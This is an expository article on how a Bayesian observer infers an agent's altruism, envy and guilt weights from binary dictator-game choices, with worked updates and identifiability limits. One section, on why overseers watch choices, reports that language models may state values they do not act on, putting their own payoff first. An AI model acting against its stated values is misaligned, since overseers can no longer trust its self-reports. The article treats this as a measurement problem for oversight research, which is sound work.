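# Inferring an AI system's social preferences from its allocation choices: what a Bayesian observer can and cannot recover

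## What do allocation choices say about what an agent values?

Social preferences describe how much an agent values its own gain, another's gain, and the gap between the two. Nobody can observe these preferences directly, so economists and psychologists have long offered people different ways of dividing money and inferred which values would make their choices likely. Researchers now do the same with large language models. A Bayesian observer starts with some beliefs about the chooser's values, sees a choice, and shifts those beliefs towards the values under which that choice was more probable. How much the observer can learn depends partly on which options are offered and partly on whether different values would have led to different choices.

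### The binary dictator game

In the original dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who must accept the split. In a binary dictator game, the chooser only picks between two fixed allocations, each giving a payoff x to the chooser and a payoff y to a passive recipient. For example, the chooser might pick between (3, 5) and (4, 2), where each pair is (x, y).

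The game is useful because the recipient has no move to make. In a bargaining game, a generous offer may come from generosity or from fear that the other side will refuse a mean one. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) point out in *Inferring Hidden Motives* that in a one-shot choice with a passive recipient, the allocator has nothing to retaliate against, negotiate over or anticipate, so strategy within the round cannot explain the choice.

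Other motives are harder to rule out. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which includes a dictator game for language models, lists fairness norms and self-image beside altruism as common interpretations of giving. Experiments with people suggest that the distinction matters. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) found that their subjects gave away 23% of the pot when each unit given cost one unit kept. They also cite two double-blind experiments, designed to stop even the experimenter from linking choices to people, in which the recipients were just as passive but average giving was only 9.2% and 15%.

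A choice between two fixed allocations can distinguish motives that look the same when an agent splits a pot. In a split, the total is constant, so every unit that a richer chooser gives away also narrows the gap, and giving could reflect either generosity or a distaste for inequality. Stanley and colleagues drew all four payoffs, two per option, at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5. That gives 625 possible games, and in many of them the two motives favour different options.

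### A utility function with four weights

To turn choices into estimates, the observer needs an equation for how much the chooser values an allocation. A common one is

U = s·x + a·y − α·max(y−x, 0) − β·max(x−y, 0)

The self-interest weight s is the utility the chooser gets from each unit of its own payoff, and the altruism weight a is the utility it gets from each unit of the other's payoff. The last two terms are penalties for the gap between the payoffs. The chooser loses α per unit of the gap when the other is ahead and β per unit when the chooser is ahead, so an equal allocation incurs neither penalty. Some versions, including one that Stanley and colleagues use, also raise payoffs and gaps to an exponent γ, so that large amounts can count for more or less than proportionally.

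Researchers call the coefficient α "envy" and the coefficient β "guilt". A positive α means only that the chooser acts as if being behind were undesirable, and an observer can estimate it for a person, a company or a piece of software without assuming that any of them feels envy. Any of the four weights can also be negative. A chooser with negative a will give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off, while one with negative α acts as if being behind were desirable in itself.

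Suppose a chooser has s = 1, a = 0.2, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The allocation (4, 2) is worth 4 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 4.2, and (3, 5) is worth 3 + 1 − 0.6 = 3.4. A perfectly consistent chooser with these values would always take (4, 2).

### From weights to choices, and back again

Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, so the observer also needs a rule for how utilities become choices. The usual one is the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing A over B is

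P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B))/τ))

The choice temperature τ sets how random the choices are. The chooser above takes (4, 2) with probability above 0.999 at τ = 0.1, 0.69 at τ = 1, and 0.52 at τ = 10, where the choice is nearly random.

Bayes' rule runs the inference in the other direction. With θ standing for all the parameters together,

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(choice | θ) · P(θ)

The prior, P(θ), is the observer's belief about the weights before the choice. The softmax rule gives the likelihood, P(choice | θ), which is the probability of that choice under each possible set of weights. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next choice. Stanley and colleagues use these parts to build their Utility Bayesian Model of how people learn one another's motives.

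A single choice illustrates what the procedure can and cannot infer. Suppose the chooser takes (3, 5) over (4, 2), giving up one unit while the other party gains three. The utility of (3, 5) minus that of (4, 2) is −s + 3a − 2α + 2β, and the chooser is more likely to pick (3, 5) when this difference is positive. Altruism can make it positive, but so can a liking for being behind, since (3, 5) puts the chooser two units behind, or a dislike of being ahead, since (4, 2) would have put the chooser two units ahead. The table shows four hypothetical choosers, all with s = 1 and τ = 1, whom the observer initially considers equally likely.

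| Chooser | Other non-zero weight | Utility difference | Probability of choosing (3, 5) | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested only | none | −1 | 0.27 | 25% | 13% |
| Altruistic | a = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 25% | 29% |
| Likes being behind | α = −0.75 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 25% | 29% |
| Dislikes being ahead | β = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 25% | 29% |

The choice is evidence against pure self-interest, but it does not show the observer which of the other three motives is at work. Repeating the game does not resolve this. After ten identical choices, the observer's belief in pure self-interest falls below 0.01%, and the other three motives remain equally likely, at a third each.

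A different game does help tell these choosers apart, so the variety of games matters as much as their number. In a choice between (5, 4) and (5, 1), the chooser is ahead either way and gives up nothing. The altruist takes (5, 4) with probability 0.82, and the chooser who dislikes being ahead takes it with probability 0.90. The chooser who likes being behind is indifferent and picks at random.

### Four families of model

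The four-weight function is a compromise between several older proposals, which differ in what they assume people care about and therefore in what an observer could find.

Psychologists who study social value orientation assume that people differ in their goals when they divide resources with another person. The main types are altruistic, prosocial, individualistic and competitive. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, turned these types into a continuous score. Their subjects chose a preferred point on each of six scales of joint payoffs, and the score is the angle arctan((ȳ − 50)/(x̄ − 50)), where x̄ and ȳ are the average amounts allocated to self and other. An angle above 57.15° counts as altruistic and one below −12.04° as competitive. Scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.915 between sessions a week apart. But the angle can't always distinguish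 inequality aversion from a desire for the largest joint total, because a consistently inequality-averse person scores 37.48° and someone who only wants the largest total can score anywhere from 37.09° to 52.91°. Murphy and colleagues added nine items to tell these two motives apart.

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model of inequality aversion in which people value their own payoff and dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are behind. In the notation above, the model sets s = 1 and a = 0, and requires 0 ≤ β < 1 and β ≤ α. A player who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the same player would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible.

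Andreoni and Miller asked the more basic question of whether giving follows from any stable utility function. They had 176 subjects divide tokens at varying prices of giving, so that a token might be worth three points if kept and one if passed on, or the reverse. They then checked the choices against the axioms of revealed preference, which roughly rule out choosing A when B was available and elsewhere choosing B when A was available and cheaper. Over 98% of subjects made choices that a well-behaved utility function could have produced. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated subjects choosing at random on the basic set of eight budgets violated the axioms.

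Andreoni and Miller described the choices with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) utility function, U = (w·x^ρ + (1−w)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where x is the chooser's payoff and y is the other person's. The share parameter w measures selfishness, and the curvature ρ sets how readily the chooser trades one payoff for the other. At ρ = 1 the chooser cares only about the weighted total, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, only about the smaller payoff. About 23% of subjects behaved exactly as if purely selfish, 14% always equalised payoffs and 6% maximised the total. The function cannot represent a wish to reduce the other person's payoff. Yet when Andreoni and Miller let 34 of their subjects shrink both payoffs together, eight sometimes did, mostly when they had the smaller payoff.

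Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, assume that the weight a person puts on the other's payoff depends on who is ahead and on whether the other has misbehaved. A passive recipient cannot misbehave, so in a dictator game only who is ahead matters. Their model is then Fehr and Schmidt's formula without its limits on the coefficients. The weight on the other's payoff is β when the chooser is ahead and −α when the chooser is behind. Competitive people have negative weights in both positions. Inequality-averse people have a positive weight when ahead and a negative one when behind. People with what Charness and Rabin call social-welfare preferences have positive weights in both positions, with the larger weight when ahead.

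That last group is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's model, and it seems to be large. Charness and Rabin found that about half of their subjects made small sacrifices that increased inequality but raised the total payoff. Their behaviour is also a good reason to distrust the labels. In a formula with no separate altruism weight, mild goodwill towards someone richer shows up as a negative envy coefficient, the same number described earlier as a liking for being behind.

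Later estimates partly support Charness and Rabin. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, fitted a piecewise-linear model of this kind to sequences of binary choices by Swiss university students. About 40% were strong altruists, willing to pay 86 cents to give the other player a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. Around half were moderate altruists, willing to pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone ahead of them. No group disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind. The students may be unusual in this, since Bruhin and colleagues cite a German sample of 3,500 people in which roughly two thirds disliked both.

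### What it means for a weight to be identifiable

Whichever function the observer adopts, the data may not determine its parameters. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for modellers in biology, defines a model as identifiable when different parameter values always lead to different probability distributions over the data. Identifiability can be structural or practical.

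A model's parameters are structurally identifiable if an observer could recover them from unlimited, noise-free data. For a softmax chooser, such data would give the exact probability of each choice in every game the experiment allows. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) describes structural non-identifiability as the case where a change in one parameter can be fully offset by changes in others, so that every prediction stays the same. For instance, doubling all four weights and τ together changes no choice probability.

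More data of the same kind cannot fix this, though a different experiment sometimes can. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) limits the claim that extra data are useless to cases "under a fixed measurement scheme". Pot-splitting is one scheme that is too narrow. As long as the chooser stays ahead, keeping one more unit changes utility by s − a − 2β, so no number of such choices can separate altruism (a) from guilt (β).

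Parameters are practically identifiable if finite, noisy data determine them precisely enough to be useful. When the problem is practical, competing parameter values predict different choice probabilities, but the differences may be small. If one set of weights implies a 60% chance of some choice and another implies 62%, an observer needs about 2,400 repetitions before the gap amounts to two standard errors. More repetitions or better-chosen games will solve this problem.

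A Bayesian observer can easily mistake one condition for the other, because Bayes' rule returns a posterior either way. Where the data cannot distinguish parameter values, the posterior keeps their relative odds from the prior. Wieland and colleagues warn that an informative prior can mask a structural problem in this way. The estimate then looks precise because of what the observer assumed.

### Why an overseer would look at choices

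When a developer, auditor or regulator asks an AI system what it values, the answer may be a poor guide to how it behaves. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices imply. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, arguing that their stated and revealed preferences are also likely to diverge because they learn from human text full of inconsistency, social norms and strategic expression. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gives the example of a model instructed to act as an environmentally concerned person. It may express that concern when asked, yet put its own payoff first when the two conflict. An overseer can observe such choices without having to trust what the model says it values.

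However, the size of the gap between statements and choices depends heavily on how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 language models' stated rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the questions about its stated values. When those answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few firm choices remained. A binary dictator game also forces a choice, so a chooser with no preference between the two allocations must still take one, and an observer who sees that choice only once cannot tell whether it reflects a preference.

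## How does a Bayesian observer learn from repeated choices?

A single forced choice is weak evidence, so an observer needs many choices and a way of combining them. In the Utility Bayesian Model of Stanley and colleagues, the observer holds a belief about the chooser's weights and revises it after every game. They built the model to describe human learners, but anyone who can watch a person or program choose between allocations can use the same procedure to measure the chooser's weights.

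### One round of updating

The observer starts with a prior over continuous parameters, so a chooser's altruism weight can be 0.1, 0.15 or any other number in the allowed range, and the observer doesn't have to class the chooser as "an altruist" or "a competitor". The model gives each parameter a bell-shaped prior, whose mean is the observer's best guess and whose standard deviation expresses how unsure the observer is. For self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, the range runs from −1 to 1, and values outside it get zero probability. These limits are strong assumptions because updating multiplies the prior probability, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. An observer who starts with them will never conclude that an altruism weight is 1.5, whatever choices it sees.

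The model approximates the continuous range of weights with a grid, because a computer can't store a separate probability for each of infinitely many values. The version that tracks only self-interest and altruism uses 21 values of each, for a total of 441 grid points. Each point represents a hypothetical chooser with its own pair of weights, and the observer's belief is a list of 441 probabilities, one for each point.

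In each round, the observer calculates how likely the hypothetical chooser at each grid point is to take each option. It averages these probabilities, weighted by its current belief, to predict the real chooser's choice. After seeing the choice, it reweights every grid point by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight toward the points that made the choice more likely. The updated weights are the prior for the next game with the same chooser. Only the first prior has to be bell-shaped, and later ones take whatever shape the choices give them.

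The observer revises its beliefs by the same rule whether its prediction was right or wrong, because only the chooser's action enters the likelihood. The model also does not include how long the chooser took to decide.

For simplicity, the observer assumes that the chooser's weights stay the same throughout. It also fixes the choice temperature τ instead of learning it round by round. Under these assumptions, the same set of choices leads to the same final belief, whatever the order of the games.

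### An update worked by hand

A three-point grid is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a chooser has s = 1, τ = 1, and no envy or guilt. The observer knows all this but not the altruism weight a, which is equally likely to be −0.5, 0 or 0.5.

As in the earlier example, the chooser takes (3, 5) over (4, 2). The utility difference is now −1 + 3a, or −2.5, −1 and 0.5 for the three candidates. The softmax rule turns these into likelihoods of 0.076, 0.269 and 0.622. Multiplying each by the prior of one third gives 0.025, 0.090 and 0.207. Their sum, 0.322, is the probability the observer would have given this choice beforehand. Dividing each product by this sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.28 and 0.64.

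Next, the chooser takes (4, 3) over (2, 4). The table also includes a third game, in which the chooser can give the other party four units without losing any itself.

| Choice observed | Probability the observer gave it beforehand | Belief in a = −0.5 | Belief in a = 0 | Belief in a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (3, 5) over (4, 2) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
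| (4, 3) over (2, 4) | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| (3, 5) over (3, 1) | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

The second choice barely changes the belief because all three candidates would probably have made it. Taking (4, 3) gives the chooser two more units and the other party only one fewer, so even the altruist takes it 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the self-interested candidate and 92% for the spiteful one. The belief shifts in response to the ratio between these likelihoods. In the first game, the altruist was about eight times as likely as the spiteful candidate to make the observed choice, whereas in the second, the spiteful candidate was only 1.13 times as likely as the altruist.

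The observer would have learned more from the unexpected choice. If the chooser had taken (2, 4), which the observer gave a 16% chance, the observer's belief would have moved to 0.04, 0.21 and 0.75.

Repetition therefore helps much more in some games than in others. If the chooser has a = 0.5, about 11 plays of the first game will, on average, bring the odds of altruism over pure self-interest to 20 to 1, compared with about 180 plays of the second. The observer learns nothing from some games. Of the 625 that Stanley and colleagues could draw, 25 offer the same allocation twice, such as (3, 3) against (3, 3), and every candidate picks at random between those.

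### From a grid to a sample of particles

The arithmetic stays this simple with more parameters, but there is much more of it. With 21 values per parameter, a grid over two parameters has 441 points, and a grid over seven has about 1.8 billion. Reducing this to nine values per parameter still leaves 4.8 million points for seven parameters, and the observer has to update every point after every choice.

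For their larger models, Stanley and colleagues therefore replace the grid with a particle filter. The observer keeps a sample of candidate points, called particles, each with a probability, and updates only those probabilities. This works because a sample can preserve the shape of the observer's belief without storing every point in the space.

To check the shortcut, Stanley and colleagues paired 50 simulated choosers with 50 simulated observers over 20 random games, varying the number of parameters from one to nine and the sample size from 5% to 95% of the grid. The filter's posteriors correlated above 0.993 with the full grid's in every condition, and the filter usually took a small fraction of the computing time. The filter therefore gives nearly the same answer as the grid, but the test doesn't show whether that answer is right or whether real choices can determine seven parameters.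 The grid in this test was also coarse, with only nine values per parameter, so neighbouring altruism weights were 0.25 apart.

### How quickly the observer learns

The assumed temperature and the width of the prior determine how much each choice changes the observer's belief. In the hand-worked example, an observer who thinks the chooser is very consistent (τ = 0.5) would raise the probability of altruism from one third to 0.85 after the first choice. An observer who thinks the chooser is erratic (τ = 3) would raise it to only 0.43, because an erratic chooser of any type might have picked (3, 5).

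A confident prior also slows learning. If the observer starts out 90% sure that a = 0, with 5% on each alternative, the same choice lowers that 90% only to 87%. The chooser has to repeat it four times before altruism becomes the leading explanation, whereas once was enough with the even prior.

However, learning quickly can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion. A purely self-interested chooser with τ = 1 still takes (3, 5) 27% of the time. If this happens in the first round, the observer with the even prior considers altruism the most likely explanation, while the confident observer's beliefs barely change. An observer that sets τ too low makes this mistake systematically because it treats every slip as evidence of a real preference.

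Stanley and colleagues examined these effects by simulating 945 pairs of one chooser and one observer. The choosers had five levels of altruism, from −1 to 1, and three levels of noise. The observers had seven starting guesses about altruism, three prior widths and three assumed temperatures. There was one pair for each combination of these settings, and each pair went through 25 rounds of randomly drawn games.

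Across all pairs, the correlation between the observers' estimates of altruism and the true values rose steadily but reached only about 0.30 by round 23. Stanley and colleagues then grouped the observers by the prior width and temperature they estimated for each. Among the third of observers with the widest priors, the final correlation was between 0.79 and 0.91, and was highest where the assumed temperature was lowest. Among the third with the narrowest priors, it was below zero. Observers with narrow priors barely move from their starting guesses, which were unrelated to the chooser, so a negative correlation is harder to explain than one near zero.

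Observers with wider priors also got halfway to their final estimate sooner. A higher assumed temperature appeared to slow learning, as Bayes' rule predicts, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.096).

Even the high correlations come from an easy task. Every chooser had a self-interest weight of 1 and no envy or guilt, and the observer's utility function had exactly the same form as the chooser's, which nobody can guarantee for a real chooser. Correlation also measures only whether the observer gets the order and relative spacing of choosers roughly right, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were half the true value. That kind of error could occur here because a posterior based on few choices stays close to the prior mean. At best, the simulation shows that an observer with a wide prior can rank choosers by altruism, but not that it can accurately estimate how altruistic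 any one of them is.

### Do people learn this way?

The idea of inferring preferences by inverting a model of choice is older than the Utility Bayesian Model. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, combined the softmax rule with Bayes' rule in the same way to explain how people work out what others like. They gave 85 students 47 choices made by other people and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular candy. In a second version, the choices involved electric shocks, and the students ranked them by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for a particular shock.

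The students distinguished informative choices from uninformative ones much as the model does. They saw little evidence that someone liked a candy when that person chose a bag containing it and three others over a single piece, as almost anyone would. They saw the strongest evidence when the person chose that candy alone over four others. The model's rankings correlated with the students' average rankings at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks, although Jern and colleagues had fitted no parameters to the students' answers.

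Two simpler models help explain why. One ranked the choices only by how likely they would be if the person liked that candy best, and its correlation with the students' rankings was −0.51. The other ranked them only by how unlikely they were overall, and its correlation was 0.74. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the choice given that preference by its overall probability. The averages hide some variation between students, however. With shocks, a formula using a single surface feature, such as the number of options passed up, could predict just over half of the students' individual rankings at least as well as the Bayesian model. Some people may rely on shortcuts that happen to agree with Bayesian inference most of the time.

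Jern and colleagues mostly studied judgements about single choices, and about objects rather than other people's payoffs. Stanley and colleagues tested learning about social preferences over many rounds by having 83 people predict the choices of four programmed agents. The "utilitarian" agent weighted its own payoff and the other's equally (s = 1, a = 1), the "selfish" one weighted only its own (1, 0), the "competitive" one weighted its own positively and the other's negatively (1, −1), and the "masochistic" one weighted its own negatively and ignored the other's (−1, 0). Each participant made 160 predictions over eight different sets of payoffs, shown as dots on a screen.

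Here the model had to reproduce the participants' guesses, whether or not they were correct. Stanley and colleagues searched for the starting beliefs and assumed temperature that made each participant's predictions most probable. Bayes' rule and the agents' choices then determined how those beliefs changed after each round. They scored each model by its loss, the sum of the negative log probabilities it gave to the participants' predictions. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every prediction a probability of 1 would score zero.

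| Model of the human observer | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Continuous Bayesian model | 5,811 |
| Best of some 15,000 Bayesian models with discrete types | about 8,470 |
| Starting beliefs that never change | 10,684 |
| Attention to the latest choice only | 12,058 |
| Equal probability for both options | 13,272 |

The lower rows suggest that people both learn and remember, since a model without either ability does far worse. In a discrete type model, the observer sorts others into a few categories, such as good and evil, and updates only the probability of each category. Three such models that Stanley and colleagues built by hand did worse than giving both options equal probability. One of them, which scored 17,381, started with the true mix of agents in the experiment. It presumably did badly because the participants didn't know that mix. These three models had fixed starting beliefs, while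 the continuous model's were fitted to each person, so the comparison favored the continuous model. The best of about 15,000 type models is a fairer comparison, and the continuous model still beat it by a clear margin.

That favours graded beliefs over a handful of categories, but it does not show that people's beliefs are continuous. Stanley and colleagues got similar results when they reran the continuous model on a coarse 5 × 5 grid, so 25 graded positions may describe people about as well as 441.

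The experiment is also narrower than the full theory. The model inferred only two parameters, self-interest and altruism, and the four agents differed only in those two. If a participant read the utilitarian agent's generosity as discomfort at being ahead, the fitted model could not represent that interpretation. The agents also never contradicted themselves, unlike real choosers.

A different game provides evidence that people can track envy and guilt. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), participants accepted or rejected proposed splits of money on behalf of another person, the "Teacher". After each decision they found out what the Teacher would have preferred. In one condition the Teacher objected only to getting less than the proposer, and in the other to any unequal split.

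Zhang and colleagues compared seven models of how the participants learned. Some were reinforcement-learning models, which keep a running value for accepting or rejecting each kind of offer and do not represent the Teacher's motives. The best-fitting model instead estimated the Teacher's envy and guilt weights and revised both after each piece of feedback. Such an observer can apply what it learns from one offer to another, because the same weight governs the response to both. But the participants also saw the Teacher's fairness ratings, so they had more information than choices alone provide. And because the study compared inferring preferences with learning responses, it does not establish that people revise their estimates exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

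### Where starting beliefs come from

After only a few choices, the observer's posterior depends heavily on its prior, and people seem to base their priors partly on their own preferences. In *Elicited beliefs and social information in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2013) had 120 people make 16 choices that affected a passive recipient. Each time, they could take the most for themselves or give up one unit to either raise the recipient's payoff by two to seven units or lower it by the same amount. About 47% behaved selfishly, 21% disliked inequality, 19% favoured a larger total and 13% were competitive. When asked what others had chosen, the selfish participants mostly expected selfishness, while the other groups had a better idea of how varied people were.

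Aksoy and Weesie (2013), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Biased Beliefs and Distributional Other-Regarding Preferences*, found a similar pattern in binary dictator games. The more weight subjects gave to others, the more they expected the average person to give. This may be rational, because the subjects had seen nobody else's choices when they stated their beliefs, and a person's own preferences are at least one data point about what people are like.

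Stanley and colleagues did not find this link. In a second experiment, 73 people alternated between choosing and predicting, and their own fitted weights did not correlate significantly with the weights they initially expected in others. With so few people and such noisy individual estimates, a modest link could easily have gone undetected. Participants correctly expected self-interest to outweigh altruism, but underestimated by how much.

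When Iriberri and Rey-Biel's participants faced the same 16 choices again, almost none of the selfish ones changed type, but around half of the others did, and the overall shift was towards selfishness. This happened whether or not participants had learned what other people chose, so repetition seems to have mattered more than social information. An observer that assumes fixed weights, such as the Utility Bayesian Model, cannot represent this change. It would treat the earlier generosity and the later selfishness as noisy signs of one stable preference, and could assign steadily higher probability to an altruism weight that did not describe the chooser at either time.

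## Which motives can no amount of choice data tell apart?

Suppose the chooser's weights stay fixed, it follows the softmax rule exactly, and the observer knows the right utility function and can watch as many choices as it likes. The observer still could not learn the overall size of the weights or tell certain mixtures of altruism and envy from mixtures of self-interest and guilt.

### The size of the weights

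As in the earlier doubling example, multiplying all four weights and the temperature τ by the same number changes no choice probability, because the softmax rule divides the difference in utility by τ. If only the weights double, a chooser that picked an option 73% of the time will pick it 88% of the time.

Researchers deal with this by choosing a unit. Abels and colleagues make the absolute values of their weights sum to one, because the overall scale "would otherwise be confounded with decision precision", which is the inverse of temperature. This loses little when the observer studies a single chooser, since the ratio of a to s is the same in any unit.

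Comparing two choosers is riskier. An observer who assumes τ = 1 for everyone will estimate s = 0.5 and a = 0.25 for a chooser whose real values are s = 1, a = 0.5 and τ = 2. The observer will then conclude that this chooser cares less about both payoffs than a chooser with the same weights and τ = 1, although the two differ only in how erratically they choose.

### Two agents that always choose alike

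Choosing a unit does nothing about the other problem. Consider two agents with the same temperature:

- Agent P has s = 0.5, a = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0. It values both payoffs equally and dislikes being behind.
- Agent Q has s = 0.7, a = 0.3, α = 0 and β = 0.2. It gives its own payoff more than twice the weight of the other's and dislikes being ahead.

They make every choice with the same probability, even though they sound like different characters. Writing the utility function separately for each side of equality shows why. When the chooser is behind, the guilt term is zero and utility is (s + α)x + (a − α)y, so envy moves weight from the other's payoff to the chooser's own. When the chooser is ahead, utility is (s − β)x + (a + β)y, so guilt moves weight the other way. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) rewrites Fehr and Schmidt's model in the same form, with weights of 1 + α and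 −α when behind and 1 − β and β when ahead.

| Agent | Weight on x when behind | Weight on y when behind | Weight on x when ahead | Weight on y when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| Q | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 |

Both agents value the allocation (3, 5) at 3.6 and (4, 2) at 3.0, so at τ = 1 each chooses (3, 5) with probability 0.65.

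The general reason is a simple identity. At least one of the two gap terms is always zero, so

max(y−x, 0) − max(x−y, 0) = y − x

Adding any number c to s and β and subtracting it from a and α leaves utility unchanged, because the payoff terms change it by c(x − y) and the gap terms change it by c(y − x). Such a change is called a flat direction because it doesn't affect the observer's predictions. Starting from P, c = 0.2 gives Q, and other values of c give infinitely many other parameter sets with the same predictions.

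In an earlier example, a choice between (5, 4) and (5, 1) helped to tell an altruist from a chooser who disliked being ahead. This worked only because each chooser had a single non-zero weight besides s. When all the weights can vary, an altruist with s = 1 and a = 0.5 makes the same choices as a chooser with s = 1.5, no altruism (a = 0), α = −0.5 and β = 0.5.

### What the choices do determine

With unlimited repetitions, an observer knows the exact probability p of each choice, and ln(p/(1 − p)) gives the difference in utility divided by τ. Three games are then enough to learn everything that two-person allocations can reveal.

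| Game | What it measures | How often P and Q take the better option at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) or (2, 2) | (s + a)/τ | 73% |
| (2, 5) or (1, 5) | (s + α)/τ | 67% |
| (5, 1) or (4, 1) | (s − β)/τ | 62% |

These three numbers determine the weights on both sides of equality, and therefore the probability of every other choice. A fourth game can make the estimates more precise, but it cannot provide a fourth number, so choice data cannot determine all five of the model's parameters.

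Subtracting (s − β)/τ from (s + α)/τ leaves (α + β)/τ. The observer can therefore learn how much more the chooser values its own payoff when it is behind than when it is ahead, but not how much of that difference is envy and how much is guilt.

Stanley and colleagues recognise part of this problem, showing that a single comparison term, −α(x − y), adds nothing to a linear function in which s and a are already free. Splitting the term into envy and guilt adds only one learnable number, the sum of the two weights, although they say it makes both weights identifiable. Their preferred function does not have this exact tie because it contains exponents.

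An observer can avoid the problem by reporting only quantities that all the twins share. Bruhin and colleagues, for example, report how much a person would pay to give the other player a dollar. In the four-weight notation, that price is (a + β)/(s − β) when the person is ahead and (a − α)/(s + α) when the person is behind. P and Q would both pay a dollar when ahead and 43 cents when behind.

Such prices still leave the motives ambiguous. If s + a = 1, the strong altruists' prices of 86 cents when ahead and 19 cents when behind fit a person with a = 0.46, envy of 0.30 and no guilt. They fit just as well if a = 0.16, with guilt of 0.30 and no envy, or if a = 0, with guilt of 0.46 and envy of −0.16. "Strongly altruistic" fairly describes how these people behave, but they could have any of these weights.

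For predicting choices between two-person allocations, P and Q have the same preferences, written in two ways. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to judge whether an AI system cares about others, or who reads the weights as separate motives and expects them to carry over to other situations, such as choices in which the chooser has no payoff.

### Is guilt stronger than envy?

The tie affects one of the main findings of Stanley and colleagues. Fehr and Schmidt's model requires the guilt weight β to be no larger than the envy weight α, but Stanley and colleagues found the reverse in the choices of 73 students. The average guilt weight was 0.26 and the average envy weight was 0.02, and about 68% of the students had a larger guilt weight than envy weight.

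In a linear model, we can't tell from choices whether guilt (β) or envy (α) is larger. Moving by c along the flat direction changes β − α by 2c, so among the choosers who would make the same choices as any given one, some have more guilt than envy and others the reverse.

Stanley and colleagues used two linear agents to check that their result did not come from the flexibility of their seven-parameter function. The envious agent had α = 0.75 and β = 0.25, and the guilty agent had α = 0.25 and β = 0.75. They scored both agents against the students' choices for many combinations of s and a. The guilty agent fitted better where self-interest was high and altruism low, which is where the seven-parameter function had placed most students. The envious agent fitted better where self-interest was low and altruism high.

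The identity implies such a pattern whatever the students' real motives. With c = 0.5, an envious agent makes exactly the same choices as a guilty one whose self-interest is 0.5 higher and whose altruism is 0.5 lower. A guilty agent with the students' average weights, about s = 0.68 and a = 0.05, therefore chooses exactly as an envious agent with s = 0.18 and a = 0.55 does. The test shows that guilt exceeds envy if the estimates of s and a are right, but those estimates came from the seven-parameter function the test was meant to check. The finding therefore still depends on that function's exponents.

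The students' fitted weights may show traces of the same problem. If noise pushed the estimates along the flat direction, altruism and envy would rise and fall together, while guilt and self-interest would move the opposite way. Altruism and envy do correlate at 0.46, and guilt correlates negatively with both, at −0.18 and −0.26. But self-interest has a weak positive correlation with altruism, at 0.18, so some of the link between altruism and envy may be real.

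### A taste for large totals, and extra recipients

Economists encountered a version of this tie when they tried to improve Fehr and Schmidt's model by adding a concern for the total payoff. Engelmann (2012), in *How not to extend models of inequality aversion*, argued that these attempts were misguided because they were equivalent to a much simpler change that needs no extra parameter. The identity above gives one such change. Suppose a chooser with s = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 also gains 0.25 utility from each unit of the total payoff, x + y. Its utility is always 1.5 times that of an ordinary Fehr–Schmidt chooser with α ≈ 0.17 and β ≈ 0.33, so an observer can't tell a concern for the total from less envy and more guilt.

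Engelmann made one exception, for analyses that combine games with different numbers of players. But adding recipients does not by itself make the motives distinguishable. If the chooser compares itself with each recipient in turn, the same identity holds for every comparison, and adding the comparisons together still leaves a flat direction, along which the weights on the motives can change without changing the predicted choices.

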